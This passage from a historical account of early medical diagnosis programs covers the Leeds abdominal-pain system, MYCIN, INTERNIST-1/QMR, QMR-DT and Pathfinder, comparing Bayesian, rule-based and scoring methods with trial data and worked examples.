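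The senior clinician had an advantage over the program, often seeing the patient hours later, when the signs had become clearer. But the program benefited from being tested in the hospital where its builders had developed it, with findings recorded by registrars rather than the most junior doctors. The program kept its lead when the trial continued into 1972. De Dombal, Leaper and Horrocks reported in 1974 that it had been right in 91.5 per cent of 552 patients, against 81.2 per cent for the clinicians.

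### The Leeds program with clinicians' estimates

Several researchers at the time argued that clinicians could estimate the probabilities, making large surveys unnecessary. In November 1972 Leaper, Horrocks and colleagues in the Leeds group published a test of this in the *British Medical Journal*. They collected clinicians' estimates of the probabilities in the table and compared how the program performed with those estimates and with the survey data. According to Hasman, it did significantly worse with the estimates, and the group concluded that large surveys of real patients were still necessary.

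This comparison is better evidence about expert-supplied tables than most trials provide. When a program built on estimates makes a wrong diagnosis, the cause may be the estimates, the assumption of independence or the examination of the patient. Here both versions applied the same method to the same problem, so the numbers probably caused the difference in their results. The Leeds group could also check diagnoses against what surgeons found at operation, whereas Betaque and Gorry had checked their kidney program against expert opinion.

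One bad estimate can reverse a diagnosis. Suppose a sign is present in 60 per cent of patients with appendicitis and 20 per cent of those with non-specific pain, but a clinician with the textbook case in mind estimates the first figure at 90 per cent. A patient arrives without the sign, and the other findings favour appendicitis by 3 to 1. With the true figures, the missing sign has a likelihood ratio of 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5, and appendicitis remains the more likely diagnosis, with a probability of 0.60. With the clinician's figure, the ratio is 0.1 ÷ 0.8 = 0.125, the probability of appendicitis drops to 0.27, and the program diagnoses non-specific pain. A 30-point error matters less in the middle of the scale. Estimating 60 per cent when the true figure is 30 changes the ratio for a missing sign by a factor of less than two, instead of four.

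The Leeds result strengthens the usual explanation in one way, since it means that filling a table with experts' estimates could reduce accuracy as well as take time. But that explanation can't account for what happened to the Leeds program itself, which had its own survey data. The test also didn't show how clinicians' estimates would compare with survey data from elsewhere, which most hospitals would have had to use.

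### The trial in eight hospitals

By the 1980s the program ran on desktop computers, and its table came from 6,000 patients in 13 countries. *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) reports a trial of it in eight British hospitals, with more than 250 doctors and 16,737 patients. The trial compared 4,075 patients from a baseline period with 12,662 from a test period after the system was introduced, and this time the doctors could see the program's answer.

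| | Baseline | Test period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First doctor's diagnosis correct | 45.6% | 65.3% |
| Team's diagnosis correct after investigation | 57.9% | 74.2% |
| Appendix already perforated, among patients with appendicitis | 23.7% | 11.5% |
| Management errors that put the patient at risk | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Deaths | 1.20% | 0.92% |

The fall in deaths could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.34), but the other improvements were statistically significant. Operations that found nothing needing surgery also became rarer. Among patients with non-specific pain who went straight to the surgical wards, the share operated on fell from 25 to 10 per cent. Adams and colleagues estimated that the National Health Service could save about £5 million a year in direct costs if the results held nationally. Each hospital needed £2,500 of hardware, £500 a year for maintenance and, in some places,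 a part-time assistant at about £3,000 a year.

### Program, forms or feedback

It is less clear how much of this was due to Bayes' theorem. De Dombal and his co-authors had already noticed that the Leeds clinicians improved during the first trial. The share of appendices that perforated before the operation fell from 36 to 4 per cent, then drifted back towards its old level after the trial closed in August 1972. During 1971, at least, the doctors did not see the program's answer in time to act on it. De Dombal and his colleagues suggested that clinicians had benefited from constant feedback on their performance and from the discipline of recording their findings for a computer.

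The 1986 trial was partly designed to separate these effects. In four of the hospitals, the organisers divided 112 doctors into four groups. One used only the structured forms, one used the forms and the computer, one used the forms and received feedback on their performance, and one had all three. With forms alone, the accuracy of the first diagnosis rose from 45.7 to 56.7 per cent. With forms and the computer it reached 64.8 per cent, and with feedback as well, every hospital averaged 68 per cent or more. The forms therefore accounted for 11 points of the 19-point gain before feedback was added, and the computer for the other 8. In a regression analysis, the forms and the computer likewise contributed about equally.

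Some of the improvement came from doctors recording a diagnosis more often. A missing diagnosis counted as an error in the trial, and the share of patients for whom the first doctor wrote down no diagnosis fell from 14 to 2 per cent. Firm but wrong diagnoses also became less common.

The trial also compared one period with another, because the organisers thought randomising patients was impractical. Doctors may work more carefully when they know they are being studied, though the four hospitals with separate groups introduced the changes in stages partly to allow for this. Adams and his co-authors thought it would be "facile" to give the computer all the credit, and described it as one part of a package that encouraged inexperienced doctors to do the work properly.

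Eight points is still a substantial gain from the computer, but a hospital could get more than half of the total improvement by printing forms, without any probability table.

### Moving the table to other hospitals

The program itself was much less accurate in the eight hospitals than it had been in Leeds. Its most probable diagnosis was right in 68.2 per cent of 5,739 cases, compared with 91.8 per cent in 1971. The lower figure excludes patients whose diagnosis seemed so obvious that the doctor didn't use the computer, but including them raises it only to just over 70 per cent. Adams and his co-authors pointed out that registrars had examined the patients in the original study, while more junior doctors examined them in theirs. That fits Warner's experience with the resident in Salt Lake City.

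Scottish results were worse. Sutton (1989), in *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?*, tested CAD-A, a Bayesian program for abdominal pain, on 6,962 cases at three hospitals. It was right in 48 to 59 per cent of cases, depending on the hospital, and an amended version in 56 to 62 per cent. The clinicians were right in 65 per cent at all three. Sutton concluded that programs based on Bayes' formula had no useful role in diagnosing acute abdominal pain. The figures don't fully support that conclusion, because a program that is less accurate than its users can still help them if it is right in some cases they get wrong. But they do suggest that the benefit depended on how good the doctors were without the program, since Sutton's clinicians did as well unaided as the first doctors in the 1986 trial did with the whole package.

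Priors are the obvious probabilities to change when a system moves between hospitals. In the 1986 trial, 51 per cent of patients at the General Infirmary in Leeds had non-specific pain before the system was installed, compared with 67 per cent at Whipps Cross in London. Findings that give non-specific pain a probability of 0.50 under the Leeds prior would give it a probability of about 0.67 under the London one. Hasman attributes such differences to local habits in how family doctors refer patients to hospital. A hospital can correct its priors fairly easily by counting its own final diagnoses.

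In 1961 Warner and his co-authors expected only the disease frequencies and patients' ages to vary between populations. They expected everything else, including the conditional probabilities, to stay constant from one laboratory to the next. Henrion's argument for storing the probability of a finding given a disease relies on the same stability. But Hasman reports that doctors at different places understood the terms on the Leeds form differently. Appendicitis may produce the same tenderness in every city, but the table stores how often doctors record tenderness, which depends on how they were taught to press on the abdomen and what they think the word means. Hasman thought that using the program under these conditions could even be dangerous. Doctors at a new site needed training before the table was valid for them, and more data from Leeds could not replace that training.

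Someone also had to decide which patients the program was for. Wilson, Wilson and colleagues (1977), in *Diagnosis of acute abdominal pain in the accident and emergency department*, studied 1,537 patients recorded as having acute abdominal pain at the Leeds infirmary. They excluded 341 (22%) because the pain had lasted over a week, was incidental to some other condition or had gone by the time the patient arrived. Hasman writes that attempts to widen the program's scope by adding gynaecological disorders and dyspepsia were unsuccessful.

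### How far the Leeds program spread

The program outlasted most systems of its generation. It was used in Leeds from 1971, spread to other British hospitals during the 1970s, and was still under trial in the mid-1980s. Studies by the World Organisation of Gastroenterology and a European project involving 19 countries found similar improvements at many of their sites. According to Hasman, however, the program never came into regular use on a large scale.

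Users in the 1986 trial mostly favoured the system. Of the 76 doctors who answered a survey, 94 per cent wanted it to be more widely available, and only four disapproved of it on principle. On the wards, however, they often did not run it themselves. Where the trial called for an immediate answer from the computer, doctors ran the program for 44 per cent of patients and a research assistant ran it for another 30 per cent. The remaining quarter got no computer diagnosis, even though project staff were there to help. Three in ten of those surveyed said the system took too much time when they were busy.

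Hasman estimates that a consultation on the desktop version took five minutes, which would add up to 75 to 100 minutes a day for a doctor with 15 to 20 patients. The doctor spent that time entering findings, usually about a patient whose diagnosis the doctor already felt sure of. None of it went on obtaining probabilities, because the table came already filled in. Hasman concluded that such programs would spread only once they were part of a system that routinely stored patients' data, so that nobody had to enter the findings twice. The hospital where Warner worked took this approach with HELP, a decision-support system that drew its data from the hospital's information system.

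## MYCIN, INTERNIST-1 and the use of rules and scores in place of probabilities

In the 1970s several groups built diagnostic programs that had no probability tables. The best known were MYCIN, which advised on bacterial infections, and INTERNIST-1, which covered most of internal medicine. If the labour of getting probabilities from experts kept Bayesian programs out of hospitals, programs without probability tables should have been easier to build and should have spread further.

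### Why researchers left probability

Peter Szolovits, a computer scientist, and Stephen Pauker, a physician, reviewed the first "expert systems" in their 1978 paper *Categorical and Probabilistic Reasoning in Medical Diagnosis*. They placed medical reasoning on a spectrum from flow charts, which make a firm choice at each step, to decision analysis, which weighs every possibility by its probability and utility. In *Categorical and Probabilistic Reasoning in Medicine Revisited*, they later recalled the early 1970s as the time when Schwartz called for computers to augment doctors' reasoning, Gorry rejected flow charts and probabilistic methods, and the first expert systems matched human experts on narrow but difficult tasks.

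Later writers cite the 1978 paper for the case against probability. Kalagnanam and Henrion (1988), in *A Comparison of Decision Analysis and Expert Rules for Sequential Diagnosis*, take four complaints from it: the probabilities and utilities were hard to obtain, the calculations were intractable, the assumptions were too restrictive, and the numbers did not resemble the way people think. Only the first complaint concerns the work of eliciting the numbers.

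Szolovits and Pauker compared four of the new programs, including MYCIN and INTERNIST, and judged that none was yet capable of truly expert reasoning. They recommended using firm, flow-chart-like reasoning to narrow the problem to a few hypotheses, then probabilistic reasoning to compare those hypotheses and choose a treatment.

### MYCIN's rules

Shortliffe developed MYCIN at Stanford to identify the bacteria behind a serious infection and recommend antibiotics. Its medical knowledge consisted of several hundred if-then rules. One rule was roughly that if the organism is gram-positive (it holds a particular stain), is round, and grows in chains, then there is suggestive evidence (0.7) that it is a streptococcus.

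The 0.7 is a certainty factor. The scale runs from −1, for a conclusion that is certainly false, to 1, for one that is certainly true, with 0 meaning no evidence either way. Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan explained in *A Model of Inexact Reasoning in Medicine* (1975) why they didn't call it a probability. The probabilities of streptococcus and "not streptococcus" would have to add up to 1, but an expert who accepted 0.7 for the first would not accept 0.3 for the second, because the expert saw the same three observations as no evidence against streptococcus.

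When two rules support the same conclusion with certainty factors x and y, MYCIN combines them like this:

combined certainty factor = x + y × (1 − x)

If a second rule supports streptococcus with 0.4, the total becomes 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.82. The order of the rules makes no difference, and the total stays below 1 unless some piece of supporting evidence is certain. If a rule's conditions are uncertain, MYCIN scales down the rule's contribution. With only 0.8 certainty that the organism grows in chains, the streptococcus rule contributes 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56.

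Rules addressed two of Gorry's objections to his own kidney program. An expert could enter advice more or less directly, and a user who wondered why MYCIN was asking a question could have it display the rule it was trying to apply.

### The blinded evaluation

Victor Yu and colleagues published a test of MYCIN's advice, *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer*, in 1979. For each of ten meningitis cases, they collected ten prescriptions, including MYCIN's and the treatment the patient had actually received. Eight infectious-disease specialists from other institutions judged the prescriptions without knowing their sources or that one of the prescribers was a computer.

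| Source of the prescription | Judgements of "acceptable", out of 80 |
| --- | --- |
| MYCIN | 65% |
| Five Stanford infectious-disease faculty | 42.5% to 62.5% |
| Infectious-disease fellow | 60% |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% |
| Resident | 45% |
| Medical student | 30% |

MYCIN covered every treatable organism. Ten cases are too few to show that it was better than the best of the faculty, but it clearly performed at a similar level. The specialists also disagreed a good deal with one another, since more than a third of their judgements rejected even the top-rated prescriber's choices. Blinding mattered because a judge who knows that advice came from a computer may rate it higher or lower for that reason.

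No hospital put MYCIN into routine use. It dealt only with blood infections and meningitis, so a doctor had to know roughly what was wrong before using it. It ran on a large time-shared computer, which few hospitals had. It was not connected to patients' records, so doctors had to type in answers to dozens of questions, and a session could easily take half an hour. Many doctors already found de Dombal's program in Leeds too slow, and it took about five minutes. MYCIN did not need a table of probabilities, so the difficulty of supplying one cannot explain why hospitals did not adopt it.

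### INTERNIST-1's three scales

Jack Myers, a prominent physician at the University of Pittsburgh, and Harry Pople, a computer scientist, took on the whole of internal medicine. Miller, Pople and Myers (1982), in *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*, describe a knowledge base of more than 500 disease profiles and about 3,550 possible findings. A profile lists the findings reported in a disease and gives two numbers for each:

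- Evoking strength, from 0 to 5, expresses how strongly the finding should make a doctor think of the disease. A 5 means that the finding occurs in no other disease.
- Frequency, from 1 to 5, expresses how often patients with the disease have the finding. A 3 means about half of them, and a 5 means essentially all.

Each finding also has an import, a score from 1 to 5 for how important it is to explain the finding. The import doesn't depend on the disease. A doctor can ignore a finding with an import of 1, but some disease in the final diagnosis has to account for a finding with an import of 5.

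The program converts these numbers into points and adds them up for each disease.

| Value | Finding present and in the profile (evoking strength) | Finding in the profile but absent (frequency) | Finding present but not in the profile (import) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | +1 | | |
| 1 | +4 | −1 | −2 |
| 2 | +10 | −4 | −6 |
| 3 | +20 | −7 | −10 |
| 4 | +40 | −15 | −20 |
| 5 | +80 | −30 | −40 |

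Alcoholic hepatitis, whose profile Miller and colleagues print in full, illustrates the scoring. If a patient has jaundice (evoking strength 1), spider-shaped blood vessels in the skin (2) and, on a liver biopsy, clumps of protein called Mallory bodies (3), the disease gets 4 + 10 + 20 = 34 points. Loss of appetite has a frequency of 4 in this disease, so if the patient's appetite is normal, the disease loses 15 points. An unrelated finding of import 3 subtracts another 10, leaving 9.

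INTERNIST-1 judges a disease's total score only against the scores of its competitors. Two diseases compete if together they would explain no more of the findings than one of them does alone. The program accepts the leading disease once it is 90 points ahead of every competitor, slightly more than the 80 points given for a finding that occurs in only one disease. It then sets aside the findings that disease explains and starts again on the rest, so it can diagnose several diseases in one patient, which simple Bayes can't do.

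INTERNIST-1 also practised sequential diagnosis, but without utilities or expected values. When the leading disease had a single rival, 46 to 89 points behind, the program asked about findings specific to the leader. When five or more diseases were within 45 points of the leader, it asked about findings usually present in those diseases, so that negative answers would eliminate some of them. It asked all its useful questions about the patient's history before moving on to the physical examination and then the laboratory, which was a crude substitute for weighing the cost of each test.

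### The 1982 evaluation

Miller and colleagues tested the program on published case conferences from the Massachusetts General Hospital. These are difficult cases in which an invited expert reasons towards a diagnosis before the pathologist reveals the answer. The group reviewed 42 cases from 1969 and kept the 19 for which the knowledge base contained every major diagnosis. Those 19 patients had 43 major diagnoses in total.

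| | INTERNIST-1 | Hospital clinicians | Invited experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct and definite | 17 | 23 | 29 |
| Correct but tentative | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Missed | 18 | 15 | 8 |
| Wrong diagnoses made | 11 | 13 | 13 |

The program performed almost as well as the hospital's own clinicians but much worse than the invited experts. Excluding more than half of the cases made it look better than it would on a ward, where a doctor can't know in advance whether the patient's diseases are in the knowledge base. Miller and colleagues estimated that the knowledge base covered 70 to 75 per cent of the major diagnoses in internal medicine. At 75 per cent, a patient with three major diagnoses had only a 42 per cent chance of having all of them covered.

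The most common fault, with six instances, was attributing a finding to the wrong disease. In one patient, the program attributed low blood potassium to a brain disorder caused by liver failure, when the low potassium was a possible trigger of the disorder and needed a separate explanation. INTERNIST-1 also counted related findings twice. It awarded points for excess levels of a certain bile pigment in the blood and again for its presence in the urine, although patients with the first finding usually have the second. Bayesian programs that assume conditional independence make the same error, so using scores in place of probabilities had not prevented it. Miller and colleagues concluded that the program was not reliable enough for clinical use.

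Using scores instead of probabilities had not spared INTERNIST-1's developers the labour either. The knowledge base had taken 15 person-years by 1982, or about seven working days per disease. Writing down the numbers would have taken only a small part of that time. A 1986 version had 40,740 links between diseases and findings, each with an evoking strength and a frequency, plus an import for each of 4,040 findings. At one number a minute, all 85,520 would take about nine months of full-time work. Most of the effort must have gone into reading the literature, consulting specialists and deciding which findings belonged in which profile. A group building a probability table of the same scope would have needed to do the same work.

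### Certainty factors as likelihood ratios

David Heckerman, one of Pathfinder's builders, showed in 1985 that MYCIN's combining formula is Bayes' theorem in disguise. A positive certainty factor corresponds to a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = 1 ÷ (1 − certainty factor)

A certainty factor of 0.7 becomes a likelihood ratio of 3.33, and 0.4 becomes 1.67. Multiplying them gives 5.56, and converting back gives 1 − 1 ÷ 5.56 = 0.82, which is MYCIN's answer. For negative certainty factors, the likelihood ratio is 1 plus the certainty factor, so −0.5 halves the odds. The original definition of certainty factors was different, but Heckerman showed it was inconsistent with the formula MYCIN used.

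On this reading, a certainty factor measures how much the evidence changes a belief, but not how strong the belief was beforehand. With a combined certainty factor of 0.82, the probability of a hypothesis rises from 0.10 to 0.38 or from 0.001 to only 0.006, depending on its prior, and MYCIN would report 0.82 in both cases.

INTERNIST-1's points also fit the likelihood-ratio model if they are read as logarithms, because adding the logarithms of ratios is equivalent to multiplying the ratios. *Diagnosis of Multiple Faults* (Heckerman and Shwe, 1993) reports that the scoring scheme of QMR, INTERNIST-1's successor, corresponds to the same model. For example, a finding with a frequency of 3, 4 or 5 is absent in roughly 50, 20 or 1.5 per cent of patients with the disease, and the penalties for its absence, 7, 15 and 30 points, grow roughly in line with the negative logarithms of those proportions.

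Multiplying likelihood ratios in this way assumes more independence than simple Bayes does. Simple Bayes assumes that findings are independent among patients with a given disease. The likelihood-ratio model also assumes that they are independent among all patients without that disease, a group that mixes people with different diseases.

In an illustrative example, 10 per cent of patients with abdominal pain have peritonitis (inflammation of the lining of the abdomen), 30 per cent have gastroenteritis and 60 per cent have constipation. Fever and vomiting each occur in 80 per cent of patients with peritonitis, 80 per cent with gastroenteritis and 5 per cent with constipation. Within each disease the two findings are independent, as simple Bayes assumes. For a patient with both, simple Bayes correctly puts the probability of peritonitis at 0.25.

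We can now use certainty factors. Of the patients without peritonitis, 30 per cent have a fever, so the likelihood ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.3 = 2.67 and the certainty factor is 0.625. Vomiting has the same values. Together the two symptoms give a certainty factor of 0.86 and a likelihood ratio of 7.1, which raises the probability of peritonitis from 0.10 to 0.44. The correct ratio for the pair is only 3.0, because gastroenteritis causes both symptoms and so they tend to occur together in patients without peritonitis.

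A rule writer can reduce the error by putting related findings into a single rule, as Shortliffe and Buchanan advised, much as Warner had merged clubbed fingertips with cyanosis. But the writer must then know which findings are related in patients *without* the disease and write a rule for each combination that matters. Once researchers understood this, rules seemed a less promising way to avoid the problems of simple Bayes. Heckerman and colleagues were among those who returned to probability, after experiments comparing reasoning methods in Pathfinder.

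### Turning the INTERNIST-1 numbers into probabilities

The Pittsburgh group moved its knowledge base to personal computers in the mid-1980s under the name Quick Medical Reference, or QMR. Doctors could use it to analyse a case, to see which diseases occur together, or as an electronic textbook. In *Probabilistic Diagnosis Using a Reformulation of the INTERNIST-1/QMR Knowledge Base*, Shwe, Middleton and colleagues (1991) chose QMR for conversion into a belief network partly because it had done better than the ward team on difficult cases in a prospective study. They called their version QMR-DT, for "decision-theoretic", although they had so far built only the probabilities and left the utilities for later.

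The network has a top layer of 534 diseases and a bottom layer of 4,040 findings, with an arrow from a disease to a finding wherever an INTERNIST-1 profile linked them. Any number of diseases may be present at once. The average finding has arrows from about ten diseases, so a full table for it would need a probability for each of the 2^10 = 1,024 combinations of those diseases.

Shwe and colleagues reduced this to one number per arrow with a rule called noisy-OR. Each disease that is present has its own chance of causing the finding, and the finding is absent only if every one of them fails to cause it:

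P(finding | diseases present) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × …

Suppose, for illustration, that diverticulitis causes blood in the stool in 50 per cent of cases and cancer of the right colon causes it in 80 per cent. If a patient has both diseases, the chance that neither causes blood in the stool is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, so the probability of seeing it is 0.90. Blood in the stool raises the probability of each disease, but if a biopsy then confirms the cancer, diverticulitis becomes less likely again, as the burglary did once Mr Holmes knew of the earthquake.

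Noisy-OR assumes that diseases act through separate mechanisms, as diverticulitis and colon cancer more or less do. It is only an approximation for plasma-cell myeloma and an overactive parathyroid gland, which both weaken muscles by raising the calcium in the blood. Shwe and colleagues listed several other simplifications, including treating diseases as independent of each other and treating a history of smoking as an effect of a heart attack instead of a cause.

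They still needed three kinds of number that INTERNIST-1 did not supply in usable form.

1. **Conditional probabilities.** They asked Randolph Miller, one of INTERNIST-1's builders, what range of probabilities each frequency value stood for, and used the midpoints: 0.025, 0.20, 0.50, 0.80 and 0.985. Those five figures filled in all 40,740 arrows.
2. **Priors.** They used records of about 192,000 patients discharged from American hospitals in 1984, adjusted for age and sex. Only about 60 per cent of the diseases had a close match in the hospitals' coding system, and the group corrected the worst mismatches by judgement. Asthma, angina and diabetes had the highest prior, 0.02.
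3. **Leak probabilities.** A leak is the chance that a finding occurs although none of the diseases in the network caused it, as with a false-positive test. Without leaks, a single unexplained finding would make a combination of diseases impossible. One of the physicians in the group judged, for a sample of 44 findings, how likely each was to come from a significant disease. The group fitted a line relating these judgements to the imports and calculated all 4,040 leaks from it.

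Import explained only 41 per cent of the variation in the judgements. The hospital statistics also had gaps. They recorded all 3,000 discharges for primary aldosteronism, a hormonal disorder, as female, so the program treated the disease as impossible in men until a test case exposed the error.

Still, a group that already had the INTERNIST-1 profiles could build a probability table for most of internal medicine from public statistics and little more than fifty new judgements, apart from the corrections to the priors. In the second part of the same paper, Middleton, Shwe and colleagues noted how much time this saved, since the profiles had by then taken more than 20 person-years. Expressing the medical knowledge as probabilities added very little to the work of collecting it.

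### The cost of calculation

Computation was a harder problem for QMR-DT than elicitation. Its 534 diseases have 2^534 possible combinations. Shwe and colleagues calculated that a computer doing 100 billion multiplications a second, over 30 times the speed of a Cray supercomputer of the time, would need more than 10^144 years to evaluate them all. A faster exact method by Heckerman took about a minute for nine positive findings, but its running time grew exponentially with the number of positive findings, and the test cases averaged 18.

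The group therefore estimated the probabilities by simulation:

1. The program draws a combination of diseases at random, favouring about 20 diseases that a quick preliminary calculation has picked out.
2. It calculates how probable the patient's findings would be if the patient had that combination, and gives the combination a weight accordingly, after correcting for the favouritism in the draw.
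3. It repeats this 40,000 times. The estimated probability of a disease is the share of the total weight that belongs to combinations containing it.

This took an average of 94 minutes per case on a Macintosh, while QMR needed 5 to 20 seconds on a comparable machine. The 94-minute wait was impractical for doctors in 1991, but Middleton and colleagues expected parallel computers to solve the problem, and calculated that 64 processors would cut the time to a minute and a half.

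### QMR-DT against QMR

Middleton and colleagues compared the programs on 23 cases from a continuing-education service for physicians. Each patient had one disease. The table also includes simple Bayes, which used the same probabilities as QMR-DT.

| Rank given to the correct disease | QMR | QMR-DT | Simple Bayes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| In the top 5 | 21 | 18 | 20 |
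| In the top 10 | 21 | 20 | 22 |
| In the top 20 | 22 | 20 | 23 |

The difference between QMR and QMR-DT was not statistically significant, but with 23 cases only a large difference would have been. Simple Bayes had an advantage because it assumed that each patient had a single disease, which was true of every patient in the test. The test also didn't allow QMR's usual follow-up questions to the doctor. The result is still respectable given how crudely the table was converted. Replacing the hospital priors with the same prior for every disease made no significant difference, but replacing the leaks with one very small figure made the program significantly worse.

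Patients with several diseases are a better test of what the network adds. Heckerman and Shwe tested three models on 20 case conferences, many of them with more than one diagnosis, using the same underlying probabilities: noisy-OR, simple Bayes and the likelihood-ratio model that corresponds to certainty factors. Noisy-OR agreed best with the final diagnoses overall. Simple Bayes tended to give probabilities that were too low, since its probabilities must add up to 1 across all diseases. The likelihood-ratio model gave probabilities that were far too high. In a patient with four diseases, it gave 43 of the 50 leading candidates a probability above 0.5, compared with five under noisy-OR and none under simple Bayes. It cannot make one disease less likely when another explains the same finding.

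Even noisy-OR was unreliable. In three of the 20 cases, it ranked the correct disease 74th, 116th and 212th. Heckerman and Shwe noted that a diagnosis made at autopsy isn't always the most probable one given the earlier evidence, but rankings this low don't help a doctor diagnose the patient.

### Mechanics' rules and mechanics' numbers

None of these comparisons examined how well experts choose the next test, which is the other half of sequential diagnosis. Kalagnanam and Henrion studied this with motorcycle engines, where the problem is much simpler than in medicine. They assumed that exactly one component was faulty and that each component had a test that showed conclusively whether it worked. Under these assumptions the mechanic always finds the fault eventually, so only the time spent on tests matters.

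Under these conditions, the mechanic can find the best plan without looking ahead. He or she divides the cost of testing each component by the probability that it is faulty, and tests in order from the lowest ratio to the highest. Suppose two neighbouring tests in a sequence have costs C₁ and C₂ and fault probabilities p₁ and p₂. Swapping them lowers the expected cost whenever C₁ ÷ p₁ is larger than C₂ ÷ p₂, so the best sequence must have the ratios in rising order.

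Kalagnanam and Henrion asked mechanics for their preferred order of testing for five symptoms, and separately for the probabilities and testing times. This is one mechanic's answer for an engine that idles badly because of the carburettor.

| Possible fault | Minutes to test | Probability | Mechanic's order | Order by ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Idle speed needs adjusting | 15 | 0.263 | 1 | 2 |
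| Clogged speed jet | 30 | 0.105 | 2 | 3 |
| Air leak | 15 | 0.526 | 3 | 1 |
| Excess fuel from the pump | 30 | 0.105 | 4 | 4 |

The mechanic's order takes 50 minutes on average and the order by ratio takes 32. The mechanic believed that an air leak was the cause in more than half of cases, but tested for it third, after a slow test for a much rarer fault. Across both mechanics and all five symptoms, ordering by ratio cut the expected time by an average of 14 per cent, though it saved nothing in three of the ten comparisons.

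Kalagnanam and Henrion scored both orders with the mechanic's own estimates, and the ratio order is the best possible for any set of estimates, so it could not have scored worse. The experiment therefore measured how far experts' rules fall short of what their own estimates imply. Because the estimates might be wrong and the rules right, Kalagnanam and Henrion also tested the effect of errors in the estimates. The ratio order kept its advantage until the errors reached a factor of about 2.5. They did not time any motorcycle repairs, and they suggested that mechanics who charge for their time may not be trying to finish as fast as they can.

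Eliciting rules was also difficult. A third mechanic refused to give any. He said that the faults were obvious to someone with long experience, but he could not describe the tests he relied on. The other two sometimes gave very different rules for the same symptom. Their probabilities differed just as much, and they even ranked the most likely faults differently, perhaps because mechanics at dealerships see newer machines than mechanics at independent garages do. When the researchers showed the two mechanics the improved sequences, both agreed that they were feasible. The explanation convinced one mechanic that the new order was faster. The other kept to his own order because it followed the chain of cause and effect through the engine.

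## How Pathfinder's probabilities were obtained from one pathologist

The developers of Pathfinder, the lymph-node program, counted the probabilities they obtained and the hours they spent questioning their expert. Most builders of diagnostic programs left no record of those hours. David Heckerman, Eric Horvitz and Larry Fagan at Stanford began the project in 1983 with Bharat Nathwani, a pathologist at the University of Southern California, who supplied the medical knowledge. *Update on the Pathfinder Project* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani, 1989) described the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck as a common frustration in the field, and as especially severe for programs based on probability.

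### The task and a sample consultation

When a doctor suspects disease in a lymph node, a surgeon removes the node and a pathologist examines thin sections of it under a microscope. Pathfinder covered 25 benign diseases, 9 types of Hodgkin's disease, 18 other lymphomas and 10 cancers that had spread from elsewhere. It could use more than 130 features, most of them visible under the microscope.

General pathologists see tissue from every part of the body and find lymph nodes particularly hard. Heckerman and colleagues cite a study of almost 9,000 cases of malignant lymphoma in which specialists changed the original diagnosis in up to 65 per cent of cases of certain diseases. A general pathologist can refer a difficult case to a specialist, but there may not be time if the patient is still under anaesthetic. A pathologist can misread the tissue, or read its features correctly and draw the wrong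 conclusion from them. Pathfinder's probabilities could help only with the second kind of error.

Heckerman describes a short consultation:

1. The program lists the diseases with their prior probabilities.
2. The pathologist reports that follicles fill more than 90 per cent of the section, and the program revises the list.
3. The pathologist adds that the follicles are packed back to back and have prominent polarity (a light and a dark side).
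4. The pathologist asks what to look for next. The program displays the four features with the highest value of information after costs, looking one step ahead as Gorry's program did. Monocytoid cells, a type of white blood cell, come first.
5. The pathologist reports that these cells are prominent, which leaves only one possible disease, the early phase of AIDS.

Before answering, the pathologist could ask why monocytoid cells mattered. A bar chart showed how strongly each possible answer would favour early AIDS or a benign overgrowth of follicles. The presence of the cells would strongly favour AIDS, and their absence would slightly favour the benign condition. Gorry had doubted that users could follow an explanation drawn from "a mass of numbers", but the program needed only its stored probabilities to draw this chart. The consultation was unusual, because several diseases normally remain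 possible at the end.

### From rules back to probability

The first version of Pathfinder used logical rules and didn't account for uncertainty. It also worked through its rules in a fixed order, so Nathwani kept having to answer questions about features that couldn't distinguish between the diseases still under consideration. The team therefore modeled the next version on INTERNIST-1. Nathwani gave an evoking strength and a frequency for each pair of disease and finding, on a scale from 0 to 1.

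The findings needed clearer definitions. One specialist called Sternberg-Reed cells, the giant cells typical of Hodgkin's disease, "rare" if there were one to five of them in four square centimetres of tissue. Another allowed up to ten. Nathwani, who alone supplied the probabilities, met with three other specialists to agree on the diseases, the features and the meaning of each term, and he decided where they could not agree.

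The team disliked INTERNIST-1's points because they had no theoretical basis, so it combined the evoking strengths using a method loosely based on Dempster–Shafer theory. That theory is an alternative to probability in which evidence can support a group of hypotheses without dividing the support among them. At first the program ignored the frequencies, but Nathwani kept insisting that he trusted them more than his evoking strengths. The team then realised that a frequency was the probability of a finding given a disease. Nathwani had already supplied what simple Bayes needed, apart from the priors, which the team set equal for all diseases.

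While Nathwani was testing the program, his colleagues switched it to simple Bayes without telling him. After a few cases he exclaimed, "What did you do to the program? This is fantastic!" He had supplied no new numbers, so the improvement he saw came from how the program combined the old ones.

### The 1988 comparison of three methods

Heckerman (2013), in *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods*, reports a formal test that he first presented at a workshop in 1988. The test compared simple Bayes with two other methods, all using the same probabilities from Nathwani:

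- **Odds-likelihood** was the likelihood-ratio model that corresponds to MYCIN's certainty factors, with its results rescaled to add up to 1.
- **Naive Dempster–Shafer** worked out the probability of a disease from each finding separately, then combined these figures with MYCIN's formula, x + y × (1 − x).

Naive Dempster–Shafer can rank diseases in the wrong order, as it does in the earlier example of a patient with a fever and swollen glands. For a viral infection, the most common of the three diseases, the probabilities are 0.56 given the fever alone and 0.62 given the glands alone, which combine to 0.83. For mononucleosis, 0.11 and 0.27 combine to 0.35. After rescaling, a viral infection ranks first at 0.52 and mononucleosis last at 0.22, but the correct probabilities are 0.33 and 0.47. Both of the combined numbers already include the prior, so the formula counts it twice and favors common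 diseases. The formula also gives a finding that rules out a disease a value of zero, which leaves the disease's score unchanged. Heckerman suspected that this second fault caused more of the error.

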